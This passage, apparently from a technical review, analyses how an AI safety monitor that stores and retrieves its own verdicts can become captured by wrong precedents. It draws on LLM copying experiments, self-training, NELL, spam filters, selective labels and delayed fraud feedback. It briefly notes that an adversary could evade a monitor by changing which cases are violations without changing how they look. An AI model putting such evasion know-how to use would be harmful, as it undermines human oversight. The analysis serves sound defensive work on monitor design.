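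| Model | Error with 4 of 8 records wrong | 6 wrong | 7 wrong | 8 wrong | Runs ending in capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% | 30 of 44 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% | 31 of 44 |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% | 32 of 44 |
| Ministral 8B | 21% | 71% | 86% | 100% | 36 of 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 88% | 90% | 100% | 44 of 44 |

To test whether the copy function describes everything that matters about a model, the researchers replaced each model with a random process that followed its measured curve. The simulated capture rate was within nine percentage points of the real one for every model. When they measured the curve on half the topics and used it to predict the other half, the average error was 7 to 8 points. But curves measured on only three topics predicted badly, giving Gemma a capture rate of 8.5% when the real rate was 68%.

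The split also depends on copying. There were nearly always just two possible answers, one right and one wrong, but this alone did not force runs toward the extremes. When the researchers replaced the model with a process that erred 30% of the time regardless of what it read, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range.

Larger models did no better. Chen's group had predicted that fewer than half of these runs would end in capture, but all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, as did 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. A mostly correct memory also offered little protection. When Gemma started with one wrong record in ten, 10 of 20 runs ended in capture, compared with 15 of 20 when half the records were wrong.

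### Facts that the models could know

In a second set of runs, two of the small models, Granite and Ministral, answered questions about the capitals of 36 real places. The planted error was the name of another real capital. The models always named some of the 36 capitals correctly without a memory, and never named others correctly.

In 353 of 360 runs that started with one wrong record in ten, the threshold correctly predicted whether the wrong share would rise or fall. This is less impressive than it looks because each run's γ(1) came from the run itself, which makes the result an explanation after the fact, not a forecast. The wrong share also fell in most runs. Only 19 ended in capture, so predicting a fall every time would have been right in up to 341.

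When nine in ten of the starting records were wrong, about 17% of the runs on real capitals ended in capture, compared with 76% for the same two models on invented facts. What the models already knew evidently protected them, but only partly. Eight unanimous wrong records still led to wrong answers 71% of the time on the least-known third of the facts and 41% of the time on the best-known third.

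### What the simple account leaves out

The drift equation describes an average, and the experiments departed from it in several ways. According to Chen and colleagues, it predicts that four of the five models would gradually clean up a memory that is 90% wrong, yet most of their runs ended in capture. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after only two rounds matched the final outcome. The researchers first attributed this to the division by n, which makes early records count most. They withdrew that explanation after calculating that the steps were large enough for the wrong share to reach either extreme until round 49.

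They leave the early commitment unexplained, but Gemma's copy function suggests a reason. Eight records drawn from a memory of nine wrong records and one right one always include at least seven wrong ones, and Gemma's chance of a wrong answer is then about 94%. If it answers correctly, the memory has two right records out of eleven, and the chance that the next answer is wrong drops to 51%. If it answers wrongly, that chance stays at about 95%. A single answer can therefore determine the run's outcome. The drift equation does not capture this because it treats the eight records as independent draws from a large memory.

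Small numbers can't fully explain why outcomes vary, though. If they did, outcomes should vary less in runs that start with more records. Chen's group raised the starting number from 10 to 80 and expected the spread within each model to shrink by a factor of 2.83, but it shrank by a factor of only 1.07. Something made successive answers depend on one another even in the larger memories.

The topic is a plausible candidate, since differences between topics accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes across the 220 runs, and differences between models for only 6%. Models may copy much more readily on some topics than on others, and an average copy function would hide this. Gemma's average error with one wrong record in eight was 3%, far below the 12.5% threshold, yet half of its runs that started with a single wrong record ended in capture. The average came from runs that had started with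 nine wrong records. Among those, retrieving so few wrong records was common only in runs that recovered, so topics on which Gemma copied heavily contributed little to the average.

A company measuring its monitor's copy function should test each common type of case separately. It could take cases with known answers, put zero, one, two or more mislabeled precedents in the prompt, and count the errors. An average over all types might look safe even if the monitor copies nearly every precedent about, say, contractors and customer files.

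### When the search ranks by similarity

Drawing records at random keeps the mathematics simple, but a real monitor searches for the closest matches. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an embedding search, which led to capture less often than random draws did when the memory started mostly correct, and more often when it started mostly wrong. When one record in ten was wrong at the start, the share of runs ending in capture fell from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were wrong, it rose from 93% to 100%.

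The search could not favor correct records, because the question was about a company's revenue and the error was one digit in the answer. It kept returning the same records. In a preliminary check, 59 consecutive searches returned an identical set of eight, whereas random draws never repeated a set. Two keyword-style methods were even more rigid, because they gave all records on the topic the same score and always returned the oldest ones.

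The researchers then fixed only some of the eight places and filled the rest at random. Capture occurred in 45% of runs with no places fixed, 35% with two, 15% with four, 20% with six and 0% with eight. They had expected the rate to fall steadily as the retrieved evidence became less variable, so by their own criterion the rise from 15% to 20% refuted that explanation. But that rise, the only one, is a difference of one run in 20, so the question is still undecided.

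A monitor falls somewhere between these setups. Its cases differ, so the retrieved records change from one case to the next, and a newly stored record can become the best match at once, as Monday's did in the contractor example. The protection that Chen's group found at low error may not carry over, because it came from a search that kept returning old records and mostly ignored new ones. The first few verdicts on a new kind of case are probably still important, because a similarity search will keep returning them whether they are right or wrong.

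### Memories that overwrite old records

The ceiling and part of the slowdown come from never deleting anything. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the Yang who wrote about AgentTrust) studies the opposite design, in which new material replaces old. Its agent keeps at most four past attempts for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the most useful failure and the latest failure. A better or newer attempt replaces the old one.

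They assume that a sound slot turns bad with a fixed probability at each step, called a here, and that a bad slot recovers with a fixed probability c. In the long run the two flows balance:

a × (1 − f) = c × f, so f = a / (a + c)

If 5% of sound memory slots turn bad in each step and 20% of bad ones recover, the share of bad slots settles at 20% whatever it was at the start, so early errors have no permanent effect.

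Yang and colleagues also planted useless entries that made up 10% of a starting memory. After ten rounds, these made up 0.15% of their system's memory and 1.02% of the memory of a rival system that keeps one entry per attempt. The rival's figure is about what dilution alone would produce in a memory that grows tenfold, so the difference suggests that replacement removed bad entries. But the researchers did not measure a or c, and their agent learned after each task whether it had succeeded, a signal that a monitor usually doesn't get.

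Without one, overwriting helps much less, because the new verdicts come from the same monitor reading the same memory. Suppose the monitor in the worked example keeps a fixed number of records, N, and each new verdict replaces an old record chosen at random. The change in f is then (g(f) − f) / N, so the resting points are still 13% and 87%. The only difference is that the memory keeps changing at full speed instead of slowing down as it grows, so it can move more easily from one resting point to the other.

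A process that removes wrong records more often than right ones changes the outcome. In the example, correcting 3% of the wrong records in the time it takes to replace the whole memory once would eliminate the upper resting point. That figure is low because the example's upward pull is weak, and a steeper copy function would require more. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about agents that operate graphical interfaces. In its model, the memory deletes records after failed checks, and the ratio of bad to good records settles at a level that depends on how often the checks are wrong. Trying new solutions more often makes the memory settle faster but does not change that ratio.

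### Why a monitor should be harder to capture

In the experiments with invented facts, copying was sensible. A model that has never heard of Baldrix Holdings has only the records to go on, and if seven out of eight agree, the majority answer is its best guess. A monitor also has the policy and the facts of the case, so it can often reach the right verdict without precedents and notice when they are wrong. Its copy function should therefore end well below 100%, though it should start above zero because the monitor makes mistakes of its own.

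Putting Bodner's measurements on easy items, described earlier, into the drift equation gives a rough estimate of a single resting point near 9%. On this estimate, the memory would add about one percentage point to the model's own error rate and would recover from almost any bad start. Harder cases or closer matches among the precedents would make the curve steeper.

This difference may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o followed wrong records here, while Yao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did not tend to follow recorded decisions. Yao's models had written criteria and a fact sheet, but they were also newer, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences. The results on real capitals suggest that outside knowledge is an important cause, since the same small models were misled far less often when they could know the answer. Nobody has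 yet run the newer large models in a loop with their own stored verdicts, so we can only infer that they would resist wrong records over many rounds.

The protection is weakest where the written policy doesn't settle a case, which is also where a company most needs the memory. Suppose the policy allows sharing client details "for routine coordination" but doesn't define the phrase. The monitor can then learn what the company means only from past decisions, just as Chen's models could learn a revenue figure only from the records. A capable model would have good reason to follow those decisions, and its size would offer little help if they were its own unchecked guesses.

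How much the model trusts a record also affects the curve. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that turns questions into database queries, grades its own answers and stores both. The agent tends to grade wrong answers too highly. Even if the search ignores the grades, a wrong record with a high grade does more damage because the agent trusts it more. In the paper's analysis, the memory settles in a corrupted state, yet the agent still answered 54.0% of questions correctly, compared with 52.4% without a memory. A contaminated memory can therefore be better than none, so a before-and-after comparison would not reveal the problem. A comparison with a clean memory is better. When Xiong and colleagues replaced a driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones to make this comparison, a gap in performance appeared immediately.

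### Missed violations and false alarms together

The equation has only one kind of error, but a monitor can both miss violations and raise false alarms, and the labels in its memory affect both. A wrong "allow" in the memory makes the next missed violation more likely, but it also makes a false alarm on a similar harmless case less likely. A wrong "block" does the reverse. A full model would therefore track both the share of violations recorded as "allow" and the share of harmless cases recorded as "block."

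Correct "allow" records of harmless lookalikes can also lead the monitor to miss violations. Suppose that, for one type of violation, a tenth of the retrieved records are correct "allow" decisions on lookalikes, and the monitor gives them the same weight as other precedents. The share of misleading labels is then 0.1 + 0.9f instead of f. With the copy function from the worked example, the low resting point disappears and the share of missed violations climbs to about 90%. This is an upper estimate, since a good model would distinguish some of the lookalikes from real violations.

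Because most records in a monitor's memory are labeled "allow," the loop should usually push the monitor toward missed violations rather than false alarms. The opposite can happen where the monitor started out too strict, such as with a type of file it learned to associate with data theft.

### Repeated and new cases

Chen's models answered one question repeatedly, but for a monitor, f and n should refer only to the records in memory that are close to the case, such as the 12 records about contractors without an agreement in the earlier example. In a group that small, each new verdict carries a lot of weight, and dividing by n offers little protection.

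A new kind of case has no close precedents, so the monitor decides it mainly from the policy and errs at roughly its base error rate. Its verdict then becomes the closest precedent for the next case of that kind. With a 5% base error rate, about one in twenty new kinds of case would begin with a wrong record. The monitor would recover in some of these, because the model can still reason from the policy, but in others it would keep repeating the wrong verdict.

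The memory's overall error rate depends on the mix of such groups. A steady inflow of new kinds of cases can hold it near the monitor's base rate even while individual groups drift toward being nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. Few groups may then have an error rate close to the average, just as few of Chen's runs were close to their average of 79%. A captured group does harm only while similar cases keep arriving. If the company stops using outside contractors, the wrong records about them remain in the memory, but the monitor no longer retrieves them.

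## What self-training shows about learning from one's own labels

Self-training creates a similar loop, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. Researchers have studied it since at least the 1990s. The model's mistakes end up in its weights instead of a memory, so the results don't apply directly to a monitor that stores its verdicts. But researchers have tried many ways to keep self-training from reinforcing mistakes, and some of them would work for a memory too.

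### How a model comes to fit its own mistakes

Self-training suits tasks with a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* is a thesis that describes the method, which usually goes like this:

1. Train a model on the labeled examples.
2. Have the model label the rest. Researchers call these answers pseudo-labels.
3. Train the model on the true labels and the pseudo-labels together.
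4. Label the examples again with the updated model, and repeat.

This often helps, because most pseudo-labels are right. But in step 3 the model trains on the wrong ones in the same way. If it labels a photo of a cat "dog," training on that label makes it more likely to answer "dog" in the next round, and with more confidence. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, use the term confirmation bias for this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels. The overfitting also tends to make the model harder to correct later.

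Arazo's group measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They kept the true labels of 500 or 4,000 images and hid the rest. The network trained on the labeled images alone for ten passes, then on all the images, with new pseudo-labels at the end of each pass. These were soft labels, which give a probability for every class (say, 70% cat and 30% dog) instead of naming one. The group found that soft labels worked better than hard ones but gave no separate figures for the difference.

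The group then tested two remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions, which makes its predictions less confident. The second puts at least 16 truly labeled images into every batch of 100, the set of examples used for each weight update. With 500 labels, an ordinary batch contains about one truly labeled image. This remedy requires no new labels, because the network sees the same labeled images more often.

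| Training method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Soft pseudo-labels only | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both remedies | 13.7% | 6.9% |

For comparison, a network that learned only from the true labels had an error of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. The comparison is rough because those figures come from different test images and a slightly different training setup, but it suggests that plain self-training made the model worse when it started with few labels and much better when it started with many. Raising the number of true labels per batch to 64 increased the error again, to 19.4%, probably because the network saw the same 500 images too often.

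Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, found that pseudo-label accuracy drops abruptly as true labels become scarce. On a simple artificial task, the final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 of 200 training rounds, the model corrected few of its wrong pseudo-labels. Adding better pseudo-labels from another method helped most at the very start. Chen's memory experiments showed a similar tendency to settle early.

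Training for a long time on each set of pseudo-labels also does harm. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 training passes between rounds of relabeling. With 50 passes, the accuracy score for labels of spoken emphasis fell from about 0.45 to 0.24 in one test. Ten passes gave the most consistent results.

### Why confidence thresholds fail

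To filter out wrong pseudo-labels, a confidence threshold discards every label whose probability falls below a set value, such as 0.9. This removes many mistakes if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong. But it keeps high-confidence mistakes, and self-training produces more of them.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 trivia questions and then trained it on its own answers. They repeated this five times and tested the model on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the fifth of the questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

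A threshold would have helped little even before the first round. The original model gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of the 600 questions. Its 120 most confident answers were all in this group, and 16 of those 120 were wrong. Sumit's group could correct the model's general overconfidence without any true labels, by rescaling its probabilities until its average uncertainty matched that of a calibrated version of the original. But rescaling doesn't reliably change which answers rank highest, so confident mistakes would still tend to pass a filter that kept the top fifth.

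Self-training does not have to make a model more confident. Suppose the model trains on answers drawn at random from its own probabilities, p. The average weight update is then zero:

sum over all answers y of p(y) × gradient of log p(y) = gradient of the sum of p(y) = gradient of 1 = 0

Sumit and colleagues traced the growing confidence to two common shortcuts that break this balance. The model trained on each answer twice, and the sampling method left out unlikely words. With both shortcuts, the model's uncertainty about its own answers fell by 60% over four rounds. Without either, it stayed flat, although the researchers tried this only once.

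A memory has a similar neutral point. If a monitor copied wrong labels in exact proportion to their share of the retrieved records, the drift equation would give an average change of zero. Following the majority label upsets this balance, much as the sampling shortcut does, and so does storing only the likelier verdict. A monitor that is 80% sure an action is allowed then records "allow" every time it sees such a case and never records its 20% doubt.

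### When the model's answers agree and are wrong

Much of the recent work on pseudo-label errors concerns test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers an unlabeled question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the answers that match it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this fails when the most common answer is wrong. Training rewards that answer and gives correct answers no reward, so the wrong answer becomes more common in the next round. The share of questions whose most common answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

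*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case. A small model was trained on its own majority answers to problems from a difficult mathematics contest, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Its answers agreed more and more often, until almost all were the same, while its accuracy fell to zero. Anyone watching only the agreement would have thought the training was going well. In another test, taking more answers per question made the labels more stable, but a larger sample can't correct a wrong answer that the model favors.

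Questions with many possible answers offer some protection against wrong labels. *TRUER* (2026) explains that if the label is one wrong number and the model gives a different wrong number, the model still correctly receives no reward. A monitor trained to choose between "allow" and "block" would not have this protection, because whenever its label was wrong, training would reward every wrong verdict and no correct ones.

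One response is to reject weak majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if it has strong support and a clear lead over the next most common one. That helps where the model is undecided, but not where it is consistently wrong. Consistent errors are common. *Pseudo2Real* (2025) gives the example of a speech recognition model that transcribed "said" as "side" because of the speaker's accent. More recordings of the same accent would not average out this error.

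A second model trained as a checker can pick up the first model's errors if it learns from that model's majority answers. TRUER therefore trains its corrector beforehand and keeps it fixed. *ABC-Align* (2026) builds on a method that uses a small set of trusted labels. The model labels the same examples, so researchers can measure its error and correct for it on other examples. These studies correct consistent errors only with information from outside the model's own answers.

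### The Never-Ending Language Learner

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to a monitor with a memory, because it stored its conclusions as separate entries and learned from them. In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (2010), Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues gave it 123 categories, such as cities and baked goods, and 55 relations, such as which sport a team plays, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL searched web pages for more facts of the same kinds, added them to its collection, and retrained its reading methods on the larger collection.

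A new fact entered the collection if one of NELL's four methods was more than 90% confident in it, or if several methods proposed it with lower confidence. This version never removed a fact it had accepted. After 67 days it had 242,453 of them. People then checked random samples from three stages of the run:

| Facts accepted in | Rounds 1–22 | Rounds 23–44 | Rounds 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories and relations | 90% correct | 71% | 57% |
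| Record labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cities | 92% | 80% | 96% |
| Card games | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The samples were small, with 100 facts per stage overall and 25 for each category. Some of the decline came from the task itself, because NELL found the easiest facts first. But Carlson and colleagues also saw mistakes that led to more mistakes, a problem called semantic drift. For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. It then learned from web pages about browsers that baked goods appear with the phrase "are enabled in," so it proposed "persistent cookies" as a baked good. A second method, which classified phrases by the words in them, supported the proposal because the phrase ended in "cookies," and NELL added persistent cookies to the category.

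The two methods were meant to make independent errors, but both had learned from the same entry. NELL's confidence formula had a similar weakness. The phrase-finding method gave a fact a confidence of 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of accepted phrases that pointed to it. Four phrases gave 93.75%, above the threshold, even if NELL had learned all four from one wrong fact. The two wrong records in the contractor example agreed for the same reason.

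The errors were also concentrated in certain categories. In the last stage, NELL accepted 2,472 supposed card games, and none of the 25 that people checked was correct. Spam pages about casinos seem to have caused these errors. The record labels it accepted remained accurate throughout.

*Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes how people later corrected NELL. From round 100 on, they spent five minutes on each of the 182 categories and relations every ten rounds, or about 15 hours for the full set. Three-quarters needed little or no correction, but 45 needed a lot. The list of emotions, for example, had grown from entries like "shame" and "guilt" to 2,636 items, including "policy relevance." One of the phrases NELL used to find emotions was "browser with JavaScript." The quickest repair was to delete everything added to a category after a certain round,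 including any correct facts.

The correction seems to have helped only for a time. Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues (2015) report in *Never-Ending Learning* that NELL received 31% of all its human feedback between rounds 100 and 166. Its most confident new predictions were relatively accurate at round 166 but less so in checks from round 261 to round 731. By round 886 they had reached 85% precision, with an average of only 2.4 human corrections a month per category or relation. The researchers had also added new reading methods by then, so the corrections can't explain all of the improvement. Some errors persisted, such as NELL's tendency to classify any phrase ending in "layer," like "cloud layer," as a position on a sports team.

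### SpamAssassin's automatic learning

SpamAssassin, a widely used email filter, breaks the loop at one point. It runs many tests on each message and adds up their points. Most of the tests are fixed rules, but one is a learned filter that uses the words in earlier mail to estimate whether a message is spam, and it can train itself while the program runs. According to the program's documentation, a message that scores below 0.1 becomes a training example of legitimate mail, and one that scores above 12 becomes an example of spam. The filter doesn't train on messages that score in between.

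To decide whether to train its learned filter on a message, SpamAssassin calculates a separate score that leaves out that filter's points, so the filter can't push a message over the threshold for its own training. A spam example also needs at least three points from the message's header and three from its body.

The learned filter can still keep a message out of the training data. In SpamAssassin's source file *AutoLearnThreshold.pm*, a message does not become a training example if the learned filter's score strongly contradicts the fixed rules. This guards against a bad fixed rule, but it also preserves the filter's existing mistakes. If the filter has learned to treat some type of spam as legitimate, it will block the examples that could correct it. The fixed rules can also introduce errors, since spam that triggers none of them may score low enough to count as legitimate.

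Later versions of SpamAssassin have an option, off by default, to train only on messages where the learned filter disagreed with the automatic label, which avoids storing the same lesson repeatedly. According to its *Automatic learning* documentation, the Stalwart mail server follows the same principle as SpamAssassin and adds automatic examples only when there is strong evidence "independent of the classifier." Neither project's documentation compares error rates with and without this separation, so the case for it is theoretical.

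A monitor could do something similar by judging each case a second time without retrieved records and storing only that verdict. In the contractor example, the model would have blocked Thursday's request based on the policy alone, so the memory would have gained a correct record instead of a second wrong one. In the worked example from the previous section, the share of wrong records would settle at 5% from any starting point, assuming the monitor also errs 5% of the time when it judges without retrieved records. The original loop settles near 13% or 87%, depending on where it starts.

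This would not have stopped Monday's mistake, which the model made without a misleading precedent. If the model always misjudges a type of case on its own, every record of that type will still be wrong. The memory would also contain only decisions that the model could reach alone. Using it might make the monitor more consistent, but the monitor couldn't learn anything new from it about the company's practices.

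### Model collapse

Self-training can also degrade the text a model writes. When each generation of a language model trains on the previous one's output, rare content disappears first, and eventually the model performs worse on its tasks. Researchers call this model collapse. Sumit and colleagues credit the finding to work published in 2024 by Shumailov's group and others. That same year, Gerstgrasser's group showed that adding the generated text to the real data, instead of replacing the real data with it, can prevent collapse.

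Later results are mixed. One group proved that, under certain assumptions, keeping only the text a model is confident about prevents collapse. Another showed that selection can speed up collapse if the selected text is biased. A third found that the gains from an outside checker level off or reverse unless the checker is perfectly reliable. When Sumit's group replaced half of the model's answers with correct ones in each round, the model's accuracy stayed about the same, at 56.9%, and it became underconfident.

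A memory that never deletes anything also keeps its original records as it adds new ones, but this did not prevent capture in Chen's experiments. Old records help only if the monitor retrieves them.

### Which remedies carry over to a memory

A weight update averages over many examples, so a single wrong label among thousands usually has little effect. A wrong record in a memory can make up a third of the evidence in the next prompt, but it affects only similar cases. The record is also easier to remove. After training, nobody can isolate one wrong label's effect on the weights, so the usual solution is to retrain from an earlier version of the model.

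However, deleting the record does not delete later verdicts that copied it. If an employee removed Monday's "allow" from the contractor example, Thursday's would remain and could keep misleading the monitor. The company would need to know which records had influenced which verdicts, or else delete every record on the subject made after a certain date, as was done with NELL.

The minimum number of true labels per batch has a direct counterpart. A monitor that retrieves three records could reserve one of the places for a grounded record, whose label someone has checked against an outside source. If the reserved record is always right, and f is the share of wrong records among the others, the average error rate in the worked example becomes:

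g(f) = 0.05(1 − f)² + 0.40f(1 − f) + 0.80f²

This equals f only at about 7.5%, so the upper resting point disappears and the memory recovers from any starting point. But this only works if the memory contains a checked record similar enough for the model to give it weight, and there may be none for a new type of case.

Confidence thresholds can also be used in a monitor that reuses its own decisions, but they have the same weakness there, since the monitor can be confident and wrong. Soft labels carry over only in part. A record could state that the monitor was 60% sure, but the model would have to take that into account, and Asadolahi's group found that an inflated grade makes a wrong record more harmful. Mixup and shorter training have no direct counterpart because they change how a model adjusts its weights.

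Wrong pseudo-labels in a memory are not always harmful. *MILES* (2026) describes a system that stores instructions for problem-solving steps and uses the model's most common answer to decide which solutions to learn from. On a set of contest mathematics problems, removing the confident but wrong solutions did not detectably change accuracy. A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful steps. A monitor's record of a wrong verdict contains less that is useful, because the reason stored with the verdict usually supports it.

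## Why wrong verdicts often go uncorrected

Checked records can protect a monitor's memory only if someone finds out which verdicts were right. In most monitoring, that information is scarce, and the verdict partly determines whether anyone gets it. If the monitor blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done.

### What happens after each verdict

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 actions, 50 of which are violations. It allows 940 and blocks 60:

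| Verdict | Truth | Number of actions | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Harmless | 920 | None, because nothing goes wrong |
| Allow | Violation | 20 | Someone may notice the harm, often late, or nobody does |
| Block | Harmless | 30 | A user may appeal, otherwise none |
| Block | Violation | 30 | None, because the action never ran |

Most verdicts get no feedback, whether they are right or wrong. In the contractor example, the customers whose addresses went to the designer have no reason to suspect anything. A wrong block is easier to notice if a person is waiting for the result, but an agent working alone may skip the blocked step or try another method, and then nobody appeals.

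Now suppose the company counts every "allow" as correct unless someone reports harm, and it hears about five of the 20 missed violations. It would calculate an accuracy of 99.5% on the allowed actions. The monitor's real accuracy across all 1,000 actions is 95%, which still sounds good, but it missed 40% of the violations and half of its blocks were wrong. Keeping every verdict in memory until someone objects is the same mistake, and it leaves the 15 unreported violations there as precedents for allowing more.

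The reports that do arrive may be wrong too. Kim and colleagues note that users may disagree with one another, misjudge what went wrong or report a personal preference as a safety problem.

### Outcomes that appear after only one decision

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper on evaluating predictions, explains it with bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that person. Testing a model on released defendants therefore measures its accuracy only on people whom a judge already considered safe enough to release. The problem affects any attempt to improve a system using its own records, because those records were "collected under the very decision system we seek to improve" (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

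The bail paper's solution relies on differences between judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, so their cases provide outcomes that can't be observed in the strict judges' cases. A company with a single monitor has no second, more lenient monitor to compare it with.

Lending data show how misleading the visible cases can be. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Of the applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on repayment, compared with 66% of the 1,967 whose applications it approved at random.

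In a simulation, a lender kept retraining its model on the loans it had approved. When tested on approved applicants, the model seemed to let through about 1.4% bad loans, but the figure was about 21% on a representative sample of applicants.

Kozodoi's group reduced this error by using an earlier model's scores to guess how each rejected applicant would have behaved. They drew many random sets of outcomes from those guesses and averaged the results. In the simulation, the typical error of the estimate fell from 20 to 9 percentage points. A company could do the same for blocked actions, but if the guesses came from the monitor itself, they would repeat its confident mistakes. Unlike a lender, which eventually learns what happened to every loan it approved, the company also wouldn't learn the outcome of every action it allowed.

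### How patrols find crime where they already look

Selective observation can distort later decisions even when every record is true. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, demonstrated this for software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Their model has two areas, one officer, and an urn with a red ball for each recorded crime in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day has two steps:

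1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same color.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mix of red and black balls is random, not fixed at half and half, and depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each color at the start, every final mix is equally likely.

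If the rates differ, even at 10% and 11%, the urn eventually sends the officer only to the area with more crime. Let p be an area's share of the balls and λ its crime rate. New balls then arrive in the ratio

p(A) × λ(A) : p(B) × λ(B)

so the area with more crime gains balls faster, which brings it more patrols and still more balls.

In this urn model, patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one area. If two areas have crime rates of 11% and 10% and start with equal records, the model's average growth gives the first area 90% of the patrols only after its own records have grown 31-billion-fold. Patrols shift faster when the difference in crime is larger or when old records are deleted, which keeps the total small. In a simulation based on two Oakland neighborhoods, one had about 57% of the estimated drug crime. With 1% of records deleted each round, the model moved toward sending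 every patrol there over 1,000 simulated days.

Crimes that residents report help a great deal because they do not depend on where the police go. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported crimes the same weight as those found on patrol, the urn still settled on the wrong share, but by their formula that share is about 60%, close to the correct 57%. This assumes that residents of both neighborhoods report crime at the true rate, which the researchers doubt.

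Their correction discards records according to how often the police visit. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in area B. New balls then arrive in the ratio

p(A) × λ(A) × p(B) : p(B) × λ(B) × p(A) = λ(A) : λ(B)

The patrol shares cancel out, leaving only the crime rates. Keeping every record but dividing each record's weight by the probability of a visit has the same effect. With the correction, the urn approached the right shares in the Oakland simulation. Predictions from PredPol, a commercial policing program, were still noisy in a simulation, but they fluctuated around the right shares.

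Human reviewers can create the same loop around a monitor. If a company sends them to the kinds of actions with the most recorded violations, they will find more violations there. They will rarely check emails to contractors, because the memory contains only "allow" verdicts for those. Reweighting the findings by dividing by the review rate could correct for rare checks, but it is impossible when the rate is zero. Reweighting also can't repair wrong labels, which a monitor's memory can contain. This problem didn't arise in the urn model, where the police records were incomplete but true.

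### When the answer comes late

In card fraud, a wrong "allow" can stand for days or weeks, even though the industry looks for its mistakes. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in a real detection system. About 1% of the cards used fraudulently were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and about 30% within a day. Most of the rest were blocked within ten days, but some cardholders reported fraud weeks later.

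Meanwhile, more than 90% of the cards had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, and about 70% had at least three. If a monitor's cases arrived at a similar pace, the monitor could retrieve a wrong record several times before anyone corrected it.

Early feedback is also unrepresentative because fraud investigators have time to check only a small number of alerts (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015). For most other transactions, the bank waits several days to see whether the customer complains. In the paper's tests, training separate models on the investigators' findings and the delayed labels worked best.

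According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), measured accuracy is biased when the delay in receiving labels, or the choice of which labels arrive, depends on the model's decision or the truth. Otherwise, the delay only makes it out of date. In a monitor, both the delay and the choice of labels depend on the decision, because harm from an allowed action may surface late, while a blocked action never produces an outcome.

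While waiting to learn which verdicts were wrong, companies often watch for unusual changes in the incoming cases. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 online payments with artificial changes and label delays of 30 to 180 days. The combined warning signals caught every change that affected what the payments looked like, but none where the payments looked the same and only which ones were fraudulent had changed. Fraudsters try to create this second situation by imitating ordinary customers, and someone trying to get past an AI monitor would have the same incentive.

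Better analysis of the existing records cannot remove this uncertainty. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this by comparing two possible worlds with identical records. In one, every recent automatic decision still awaiting its label is wrong, and in the other, every one is right. Any method that uses only the records must give the same answer in both worlds. A company therefore has to assume some limit on how quickly the risks can change, and the older its evidence is, the more its conclusions depend on that assumption.

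### Agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Without outcomes, a company might judge its monitor by consistency and check whether new verdicts match earlier ones on similar cases. The worked example from the section on drift shows the danger. That monitor retrieves three records at random and errs more often the more of them are wrong. If all the cases are of one type and call for the same verdict, its agreement with the majority of the retrieved records is easy to calculate:

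| Wrong records in the memory | New verdicts that are correct | New verdicts that match the retrieved majority |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 87% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 60% | 39% | 84% |
| 80% | 19% | 88% |
| 87% | 13% | 90% |

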